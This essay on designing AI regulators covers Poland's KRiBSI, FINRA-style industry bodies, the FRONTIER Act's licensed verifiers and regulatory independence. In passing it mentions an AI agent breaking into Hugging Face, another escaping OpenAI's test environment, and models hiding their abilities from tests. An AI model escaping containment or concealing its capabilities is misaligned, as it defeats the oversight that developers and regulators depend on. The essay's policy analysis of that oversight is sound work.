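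Several countries have merged their financial supervisors, which offers some evidence on putting AI regulation in one agency. As interface recounts, Richard Abrams and Michael Taylor argued in a 2000 International Monetary Fund paper that a merged agency uses scarce specialists more efficiently. But when Norway assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers, it lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency. This suggests that a single AI agency should still keep separate teams for fields such as health and finance.

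| Form | Main strength | Main cost | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a forum | They know their industries and already have powers | Each needs AI specialists, and models themselves may fall outside everyone's remit | Short for the regulators; Ireland allowed 11 months for its coordinating office |
| Unit inside a ministry | It can use the ministry's staff, offices and services | The minister controls its money and people | Months to open; the AI Office waited more than two years for enforcement powers |
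| Agency with one head | Quick decisions and clear responsibility | One appointment can change its direction | About a year from law to opening for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2010–2011) |
| Agency led by a commission | Several views, and harder to capture through one person | Slower decisions and shared blame | About 30 months from first consultation to enforcement in Poland (2024–2026) |

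These times are not strictly comparable, because the American figure leaves out the years of argument before the law passed. But the political work usually takes longer than the hiring, and a government that starts it only after an accident will probably still have no regulator when the next one happens.

### Poland's commission

Of the 19 countries, only Poland and Lithuania gave all market surveillance of AI to one body. Lithuania used its communications regulator, while Poland created a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, from its Polish initials). Poland had a good argument for creating a new body, but KRiBSI lost much of its intended independence.

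In an open consultation held by Poland's digital ministry in April 2024, a large majority of respondents wanted a new authority. The government later explained why it chose one in a memorandum (*Uzasadnienie*) to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. It had found no existing institution with both the legal status and the qualified staff that the AI Act requires. The regulators for competition, telecommunications and data protection had all recently taken on serious new duties.

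The main argument for a single authority in Poland was the scarcity of experts. The AI Act expects an authority's staff to understand AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant legal standards. If Poland had divided the work, every regulator would have needed people with all of this knowledge, and the regulators would have competed with each other to hire them. A single authority avoids that, but it still has to compete with private companies, which can usually pay more.

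In September 2025, Poland's digital ministry proposed a fully independent authority. A commission would make decisions, and a separate bureau, with 100 staff by 2027, would do the daily work. The plan would cost 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years.

The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new institution with its own place in the state budget. It first suggested creating a unit inside the digital ministry, then placing the commission within the telecommunications regulator, much as Lithuania had done. Both suggestions were reasonable for a ministry whose job is to limit spending, and the second would probably have protected independence better than what followed.

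The digital ministry then sent the government's Standing Committee two versions of the draft law, and in February 2026 the committee approved the one without the independent bureau. The ministry would now provide the staff, with 70 experts planned by 2027. The ten-year cost fell by 38% to about 278 million zloty (€65 million), while the number of posts fell by only 30%, leaving less money for each person. The authority would still not be small by European standards, with more than twice as many planned staff as Spain's agency had in mid-2025.

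The change in control may matter more than the cut. An earlier draft gave KRiBSI's chair exclusive authority over personnel in the ministry unit that serves the commission. The February draft gave it to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The government had told parliament that a minister could not supervise AI because the supervisor must be independent of the government administration, but it left the supervisor's staff and money inside a ministry. The drafters added safeguards. Staff answer to the chair and are legally independent when they act for the commission, and only the commission can decide whether somebody has broken the law.

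#### Seats for other regulators

To make up for its lack of sector knowledge, KRiBSI gives other regulators a place on the board. In the Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the version of the law that the lower house passed in June, the board has seven members: the chair, two deputies, and one member each from the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. It decides by simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair breaks ties. The four outside members can therefore outvote the chair and both deputies if they vote together, which gives them more influence than a seat in a forum would. However, they are not paid for this work and have other jobs.

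The choice of regulators leaves gaps, since none of the four supervises hospitals, schools or the police, and the data protection authority has no vote. The chair can invite bodies without a vote to advise at meetings, and the law requires KRiBSI to cooperate with many of them. In *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, Króliński (2026), who also wrote the interface study, calls the model a gamble on whether one body can learn enough about every sector where risky AI systems operate.

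Poland's choice of a central regulator may be temporary. The government told parliament that the law did not yet cover high-risk systems, and that regulators for fields such as medicine, transport and public safety would eventually help supervise them. If they do, Poland will be closer to the divided model it rejected, but with a central team of specialists that the other regulators can consult.

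#### What has happened since the law passed

The Sejm approved the law on 11 June 2026 by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). The president signed the final version on 24 July, as Gazeta Prawna's *Ważna zmiana dla AI w Polsce. Jest podpis prezydenta* reported. The law took effect on 11 August, a year after the EU's deadline for naming an authority.

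Parliament dropped measures "in the nature of bans and orders", according to the digital ministry's list of changes, reproduced in Forsal.pl's *Nowe przepisy o sztucznej inteligencji podpisane*. KRiBSI seems to have kept at least some of these powers. According to TVN24's *Od dzisiaj można składać skargi na AI*, it can still order a company to stop using or withdraw a system that directly endangers life, health, safety or fundamental rights.

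The new body's independence became an issue before it had done any work, when its chair was being chosen. In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civil society organisations asked parliament on 10 September to publish the list of candidates and question them in public. Five days later, the Senate held a public hearing with the candidate Pamela Krzypkowska. Civil society representatives asked about the regulator's independence, among other things, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie*.

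They had grounds to ask, because Krzypkowska had been a department director at the digital ministry, responsible for Poland's national language model and two AI computing centres. The Sejm appointed her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm*. The law had passed almost unanimously, so the abstentions suggest that the idea of a regulator had wider support than the choice of its first head. But she has a technical education and has worked at Microsoft, and her knowledge of the ministry may help her get staff and money from it. Her independence will be easier to judge when KRiBSI first has to rule on a project that the ministry supports.

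Staffing is already a problem. In October, KRiBSI's team had six people, including Krzypkowska. According to Wprost's *Organ stojący na straży polskiego AI ma 6 osób*, the director of the ministry department that serves it described finding people with AI experience as the biggest challenge. The government was right about this shortage when it argued for centralising, but a single employer still has to persuade experts to join.

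On 28 October, KRiBSI gained the power to take complaints, inspect companies and fine them. Some of the AI Act's bans, including the one on most systems that detect employees' emotions at work, had applied since February 2025, so for almost 21 months Poland had no AI authority to enforce them. Krzypkowska plans to make emotion recognition at work one of the subjects of the first inspections, along with apps that create fake nude images of people. By early November, KRiBSI had held its first meeting, opened its online services and started looking for members of its advisory council.

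The small staff also creates a legal risk. For 150 zloty (about €35), a company can ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its plans. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation stands and protects it from fines, as long as it described the facts correctly. In Infor.pl's *Prezydent podpisał ustawę o sztucznej inteligencji*, the employers' confederation Lewiatan welcomed these opinions as especially valuable to smaller companies and urged KRiBSI to hire people who understand both the law and the technology.

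The deadline is a good way to make an authority work quickly, but only if the authority has enough people. In the June version of the law, KRiBSI can correct a mistaken opinion later, but it cannot penalise a company for having relied on it. A regulator with too few lawyers could therefore lose an argument by missing the deadline. The number of opinions that take effect by default would be an early, easily counted sign of whether KRiBSI has enough staff, and would be worth including in the chair's mandatory annual report to parliament.

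### Sector rules or a commission in the United States

The same choice is open in the United States. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in September 2026 that "AI regulation should be use case and sector specific". ExecutiveGov reported that he pointed to drone delivery, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostics, which different federal agencies already oversee. President Trump had just announced an "AI Force", which Kratsios expected to coordinate the government's AI work across agencies. Trump gave no date for setting it up and had not yet chosen the "czar" who would help lead it.

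Kratsios's position has much the same strength as the British regulators', but it assumes that each AI system belongs to a sector. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was not yet part of any product, so neither a transport nor a medical regulator would have been monitoring it. Ten members of the House from both parties cited incidents involving autonomous agents when they pressed their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. A White House coordinator could call the agencies together after such an incident, but could not give them any authority that Congress had not granted.

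The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House, wants a new body. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), published on 11 September, contains 16 notes on its design, which he calls "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". The commission would probably have five members, including a chair. Sunstein prefers this model, used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to a single head, as at the Environmental Protection Agency, because he thinks several members deliberate more and bring more perspectives to the top of the agency.

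Sunstein's commission would have the power to investigate companies, require regular reports from them, make rules and impose civil penalties. Courts could review its rules and penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Its rules would generally have to take account of costs and benefits, and in certain cases it might have to consult officials such as the secretaries of defence and state. Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license them.

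Independence is the least certain part of the plan. Sunstein sees a good argument for insulating the commission from politics, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to do this after the Supreme Court's recent ruling on the president's power to dismiss agency leaders. Instead, the president could publicly promise not to remove members without good cause. No court could enforce that promise, although breaking it might hurt the president politically. Without secure terms, a five-member commission loses one of its main advantages over a single head, because the president could dismiss all five members.

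A commission may also be too slow for emergencies. Five commissioners can discuss a rule for months, but an order to contain a runaway AI agent may have to go out within hours. Congress could let the chair issue such an order alone, but have it lapse unless a majority of the commission confirmed it within a few days.

Sunstein also suggests that the commission might have to publish a report on AI risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version. That deadline looks ambitious, since Poland's KRiBSI had six people about two months after its law took effect and was still recruiting. An American commission could meet the deadline more easily if Congress moved CAISI's testers into it, because they would have already examined the models.

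## Giving part of the job to industry-run or private bodies

Several American proposals from 2026 would give part of an AI regulator's job to private bodies, because public agencies struggle to hire people who understand AI. Some would create a supervised industry body, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency. Others would rely on licensed verifiers, private auditors that the government approves to check developers. In both designs a public agency is formally in charge, but its actual control depends on who chooses and pays the checkers and on what happens when a company ignores them.

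### How FINRA polices brokers

Most proposals for an industry body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

Brokerage firms must join FINRA, which the industry funds. FINRA drafts the rules, but they take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC can also add to them or delete them. Approved rules bind members with the force of law. FINRA inspects firms, investigates violations, and can fine or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors must have no material business relationship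 with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one.

Because membership is compulsory, a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning. The public majority makes it harder for firms to vote themselves easy rules. The SEC's approval gives the rules their legal force, because American courts do not let private bodies bind others on their own authority. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

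FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one from time to time than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that should have had the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may be quick to see misconduct, but zero still looks low for an industry of that size.

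An AI version of FINRA would also be far smaller. Only a handful of models now on the market exceed the compute threshold that Thomas proposes for membership, so the body could have fewer members than FINRA has governors. A single AI developer could supply a large share of the body's expertise and votes, making it far more important than any one broker is to FINRA and probably hard to punish.

### Three plans for an AI version

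Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. The idea spread in July, after US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest models and the government had pressed OpenAI to change a release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and the industry wanted a more predictable process.

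The best-known version is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July. It proposes a standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US. The body would initially develop its tests in consultation with the companies, but Hassabis thinks it should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers cannot tune their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

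Days later, the press reported on a White House plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to create an independent AI regulator. It would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, would help AI companies set the standards. It was unclear from the report which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

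| | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not known | Independent governors outnumber elected industry governors by two or three |
| Who decides which models count as frontier | The body itself, using benchmarks | Not known | The supervising agency |
| Power over releases | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Not known | Models must pass safety tests before use, even inside the company |
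| Supervisor | The federal government, with no agency named | SEC | An agency built from CAISI (now CAISSI), within the Commerce Department |

Deciding which models count as frontier determines which companies must obey the rules and which get a vote on them. Thomas gives the decision to the supervising agency because established companies would define the category to suit themselves. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would set and update the benchmarks, so its independence would depend heavily on its board.

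The plans also differ on which agency should supervise the industry body. The SEC has the most experience of this kind of supervision. But Thomas points out that it has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has more of the right expertise. Thomas would move CAISI's model testing out of NIST, which is not a regulator, and make it the core of the new agency.

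Thomas also considers what an industry body would do after its first set of rules, when its members would have little reason to write more than the law required. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Companies would presumably rather draft a rule themselves than have officials do it. The threat of an official rule works only if the supervisor has people who could write a good one, so the government would still need its own experts.

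Enforcement staff, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixed the problem. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

Other AI leaders wanted different arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international forum led by the US. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start, but said the plan needed a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory.

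### What happened to the White House plan

Officials drafted an executive order to create an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had each spoken to President Trump about their concerns. They asked who would sit on the body and worried that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. In July, Musk had publicly called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall".

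In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It mostly covers measures such as internal and external safety audits, and it allows for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Unlike FINRA, the accord has no compulsory membership and no government agency that can reject a weak rule, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond embarrassment.

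In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups had instead urged Congress to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes legislation more likely. But on 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the shape of any AI law was still unclear. By early December the United States had no supervised industry body for AI.

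### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed plan for licensed verifiers. Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

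A licensed verifier would be required only for "very large" frontier developers, which are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller frontier developers with at least $1 billion in such spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, but their auditors would not need a licence. A licensed verifier would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough. Its work would cover models that the company uses only internally, such as the agent that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July.

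#### Whether the findings bind

A verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether the response was enough. The developer would then send that opinion to the under secretary, no later than 30 days after receiving the report.

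A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting a correction the verifier recommends. The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but does not make clear whether the developer or the verifier would have to take that action. The drafters should settle this, because it determines whether developers can be required to make the corrections a verifier recommends.

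Verifiers would have more influence in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. For lesser dangers, the main pressure would come from publicity, which the bill also limits. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, but not the verifier's later opinion on the developer's response. The public could therefore learn that a verifier had asked for stronger safeguards without learning that it considered the response inadequate.

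#### What keeps verifiers careful

The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a reason to record every serious doubt, even when the client would prefer they didn't. It may also lead them to protect themselves by writing long reports full of minor warnings.

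Victims of a catastrophe, however, could rarely sue a verifier. They would have to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A verifier that had followed its obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. This protection has a practical purpose, since few insurers would want to cover a small audit company against a disaster that could cost billions. But fear of lawsuits helps keep other auditors careful, so with verifiers the government would have to rely almost entirely on its power to revoke licences.

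Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These evaluators too would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Registration is quicker than licensing and would let more evaluators start work, but the government would learn less about their methods before relying on them.

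### Where the idea comes from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a more ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they can achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them. These regulators compete, so they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of controlling risk. The government supervises a few regulators instead of inspecting every company, and it can withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses the target.

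Like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be licensed and would compete with each other, but they would mostly make recommendations rather than regulate. Fathom, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, favours a competitive market of verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill does not fix one testing method in law, so verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops.

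This argument depends on the government being able to observe outcomes. It works fairly well for car accidents, which happen often enough to compare. But suppose that one verifier's clients run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and another's run a 1% risk. The first verifier's clients would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second's would have a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which verifier was better. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods and by smaller incidents, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to do without.

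*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, offers a general model of such arrangements. It has a regulator, a target (the company the regulator wants to influence) and an intermediary between them, which can be an auditor, a certifier or an industry association. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, such as expertise, staff or public trust. In this model, intermediaries also add a route to capture, because a company that cannot win over the regulator may win over the intermediary, whose reports the regulator may go on trusting. FINRA and a licensed verifier are both intermediaries, but FINRA belongs to the companies it checks, while a verifier only works for them.

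### What happened with credit ratings and Boeing

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have usually paid for their own ratings. American regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, for example on how much capital a bank must hold, so many issuers practically needed one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling a package of mortgages could show it to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top rating that year.

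The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. Bad incentives and weak science probably made each other worse, since an analyst without a firm method can easily settle on the number the client wants. The science of AI testing is also weak at present. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, call the issuer-pays system the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

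The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. It requires rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. But each developer would still choose its own verifier, and the bill would not require it to change verifiers after a few years. A verifier with one or two giant clients could not easily afford to lose either.

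In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, so that issuers could no longer shop around for ratings. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the system. A similar system would be easier to set up for AI, because the under secretary would have only a few developers to match with verifiers. Developers could still pay the verifiers, as long as they had no say in which one they got.

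The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do some of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing's own managers selected and supervised the employees who acted on the agency's behalf. These employees helped certify the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

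A House of Representatives committee, which published its report in 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents doing this work, 39% had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international review panel found that FAA staff did not fully understand the software. The panel thought they would probably have examined it more closely if they had.

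The FAA had relied on delegation for decades because it could not have employed enough engineers to check everything. Flying became much safer in that time, so delegation did not make the crashes inevitable. The problem was that the FAA delegated work on an unfamiliar feature without understanding the feature. In 2020 Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each person who does this work and by creating penalties for managers who interfere with them.

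A licensed verifier is in a better position than Boeing's employees were, because the developer doesn't decide whether the verifier's staff get promoted. But the FRONTIER Act repeats part of the FAA's mistake. If the under secretary doubts a verifier's findings, the bill provides for another assessment by a licensed verifier rather than a test by government staff. An agency that always relies on other people's tests will have trouble recognising unfamiliar cases. It should keep enough testers to repeat some assessments itself, and it should handle new kinds of danger directly until it understands them.

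### Objections and replies

#### The companies would control their own checker

Graham Steele argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) that financial regulation shows industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas replies that careful design can prevent capture. In Thomas's design, developers would elect their governors rather than get one seat each, and independent governors would hold the majority. The supervisor could act against a developer directly, so the industry body would gain nothing by ignoring a violation. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals inspected.

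Rivalry between companies helps when a rule hurts one more than another, but it helps much less when they would all like to avoid the same expensive test. Thomas's method for choosing independent governors would also require each candidate to win a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas intends this to produce people whom the industry respects, but it also lets the companies block anyone they expect to be strict. A simple fix would be to let the industry governors comment on candidates but not vote on them.

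Even a good board can slowly lose its focus on the public. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe this concern about FINRA, where it is known as "composition drift". The public governors' own interests would shift, while the official count would stay at 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

#### The rules would favour the largest companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up may not. Axios reports that critics therefore fear safety rules will protect the biggest companies from competition. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, who run large companies themselves, made a similar complaint to Trump.

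Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent $10 billion. These exemptions answer much of the objection, but a company just below the line would face the full costs as it grew. Open models are a harder problem because other companies run them, and the original developer may have no reason to pay for American tests. Thomas suggests that the supervisor test such models at public expense and keep a register of those it has cleared.

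Thomas would also make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them votes or board seats. Foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges on these terms, and Chinese staff could not get the clearances needed to see the most sensitive tests. But a body with only American members will find it harder to persuade other governments that its standards are neutral. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations.

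#### The government would gradually take over

The opposite worry is that an industry body would not stay private for long. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how this happened in finance. The securities law of 1934 let stock exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in if needed. Gaps emerged, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce the exchanges' rules. Frazier accepts that some of this expansion was justified.

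In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The more a private body can hurt a company, the more government review it needs, and each review takes away some of the speed that justified using a private body. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would hurt companies far more than most of FINRA's decisions do. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA enforces federal law and that only people appointed by the process in the Constitution may do that.

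Frazier proposes dividing the work among several small private bodies, each overseen by the agency that knows the risk it covers. One for cyber risks could answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The testing centre, CAISI, would set a minimum standard for all of them. Private bodies could write tests and carry out audits, but a federal agency would either make any decision to fine a company or stop a release, or promptly review it before it took effect.

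Dividing the job by power is convincing, and would probably survive a court case better than one all-purpose body. Dividing it by danger is less convincing, because a single model can be good at both hacking and biology, so its developer would face several bodies with different procedures. No existing agency is responsible for loss of control, so it would presumably fall to the testing centre, which cannot give orders. A government takeover also may not count as failure, because if officials step in when the industry body has been too lenient, the public is better off even though the original plan has not survived.

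### Separating standards, tools and evaluation

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not think a board's make-up can solve the conflict of interest, so they would split the work into three parts with separate funding. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops common AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. For this part, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified defence work, with civil rights groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

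Companies would supply money and engineering where these are most useful, without buying influence over what counts as a pass. Shared tools would also make results from different evaluators comparable, which might not happen under the FRONTIER Act if each competing verifier used its own methods. Companies would still have some influence through the tools they choose to build. A standard that forbids models from hiding their abilities has little effect if nobody builds a tool to detect this, so the group writing the standards needs some money to commission its own tools.

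Any arrangement that puts the results from all developers in one place creates a security risk. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Several competing verifiers would each hold less, but a spy could get some of the material by breaking into any one of them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict how verifiers handle material, and requires verifiers to describe in their reports any serious limits on their access.

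### Signs that the checks have become too lenient

A regulator can spot problems in the bodies it oversees without repeating every test. If developers tend to change verifiers soon after a critical report, verifiers will learn to be less critical, so the government should publish every change of verifier and the reason for it. The regulator should also check whether an industry body is leaving its powers unused, as FINRA did with its "restricted" label in the label's first year. It should count how many of the body's rules it has sent back or had to write itself, because a long run of approvals may mean either that the rules are good or that nobody at the regulator is able to criticise them.

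The most direct check on a verifier is to have another one assess the same model separately. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and it would make sense to order these at random as well as after incidents. If the two reports disagreed about a serious danger, government testers would need to examine the model themselves.

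## Protecting decisions from political pressure

When two private verifiers disagree about a dangerous model, government testers can resolve the dispute only if nobody above them dictates their findings. Pressure is most likely when a finding would cause political problems, for example by delaying a model that a minister has praised or by angering another country during trade talks. Protections can make such pressure harder to apply, but they also make the regulator less accountable to voters.

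### Why a government would tie its own hands

Governments often have short-term reasons to break long-term promises. Suppose a government promises to block any model that fails a safety test, and the country's leading developer fails one a month before an election. Blocking the model would then look very unattractive. Developers can predict this, so they have less reason to prepare for the test, which makes the promise much less effective even before anyone breaks it.

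*Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) traces this idea to a 1977 article by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. One remedy is to give the decision to an agency that the government can't easily overrule and whose head doesn't have to win elections. Giving up some control makes the government's promise easier to believe.

Gilardi tested this explanation on 33 regulators in seven western European countries. Governments gave more independence to those that regulate markets, such as electricity and telecommunications, than to those that protect people from unsafe food or medicines. This makes sense if independence is mainly a way to reassure investors, but the theory predicted that safety regulators would benefit too. An AI regulator would deal largely with safety, so a government may not see much need to make it independent unless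 somebody argues for it.

A government may also want to protect its policy from its successors, a motive that *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) discusses. The Trump administration, for example, removed the word "safety" from the name of the Biden-era testing centre within five months of taking office.

The democratic objection to an independent regulator is that voters cannot remove it, even when its decisions put them out of work or expose them to danger. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued that when officials answer to the president, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" if things go wrong. He added that agencies free of the president's control are still subject to politics, because they come to depend more on Congress.

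Roberts argued nearly the opposite on the same day, in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). During the Revolutionary War, Congress had printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. To solve the problem, Roberts wrote, Congress "would have to tie its own hands" and let another institution create money.

A sensible compromise is for elected politicians to decide how much risk the public should accept, and for the regulator to decide whether a particular model stays within that limit. A minister usually knows less than the testers about what a model can do. But these decisions are harder to separate for AI than for cars, because nobody has yet agreed on a measurable limit. An official who calls an AI risk "acceptable" is also making a political choice, so the objection to leaving such decisions to unelected officials is stronger than it would be for a familiar technology.

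### The legal tools

Protection from political pressure starts with appointments, because a minister who picks a sympathetic person to run the regulator may never have to give an instruction. The law can require parliament to approve the choice, as it does for the chair of Poland's KRiBSI, and can demand relevant qualifications. Neither guarantees independence. Ireland, for example, appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner (Zenner and Koomen, 2026, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*).

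A fixed term lets the head of a regulator outlast the government that appointed them. Terms longer than the electoral cycle help most, and a ban on reappointment removes one reason to please politicians. On a board, staggered terms stop one government from replacing everybody at once. Members of the board of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, serve staggered 14-year terms.

A fixed term protects nobody if a minister can end it at will, so the law also has to limit the grounds for dismissal. A common American formula is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Vague grounds do damage even if nobody uses them because, as Roberts pointed out in *Cook*, a board member who could be dismissed for any alleged misstep would have that in mind when voting. Anyone facing dismissal therefore needs notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it, and a court that can check whether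 it is a pretext.

A ban on instructions to the regulator stops ministers from deciding individual cases. It should still let them set general policy, preferably in writing and in public, since voters hold them responsible for it. Ministers could evade the ban by telephone, because a call leaves no document. Requiring officials to log every contact with ministers about a case would at least make such calls riskier.

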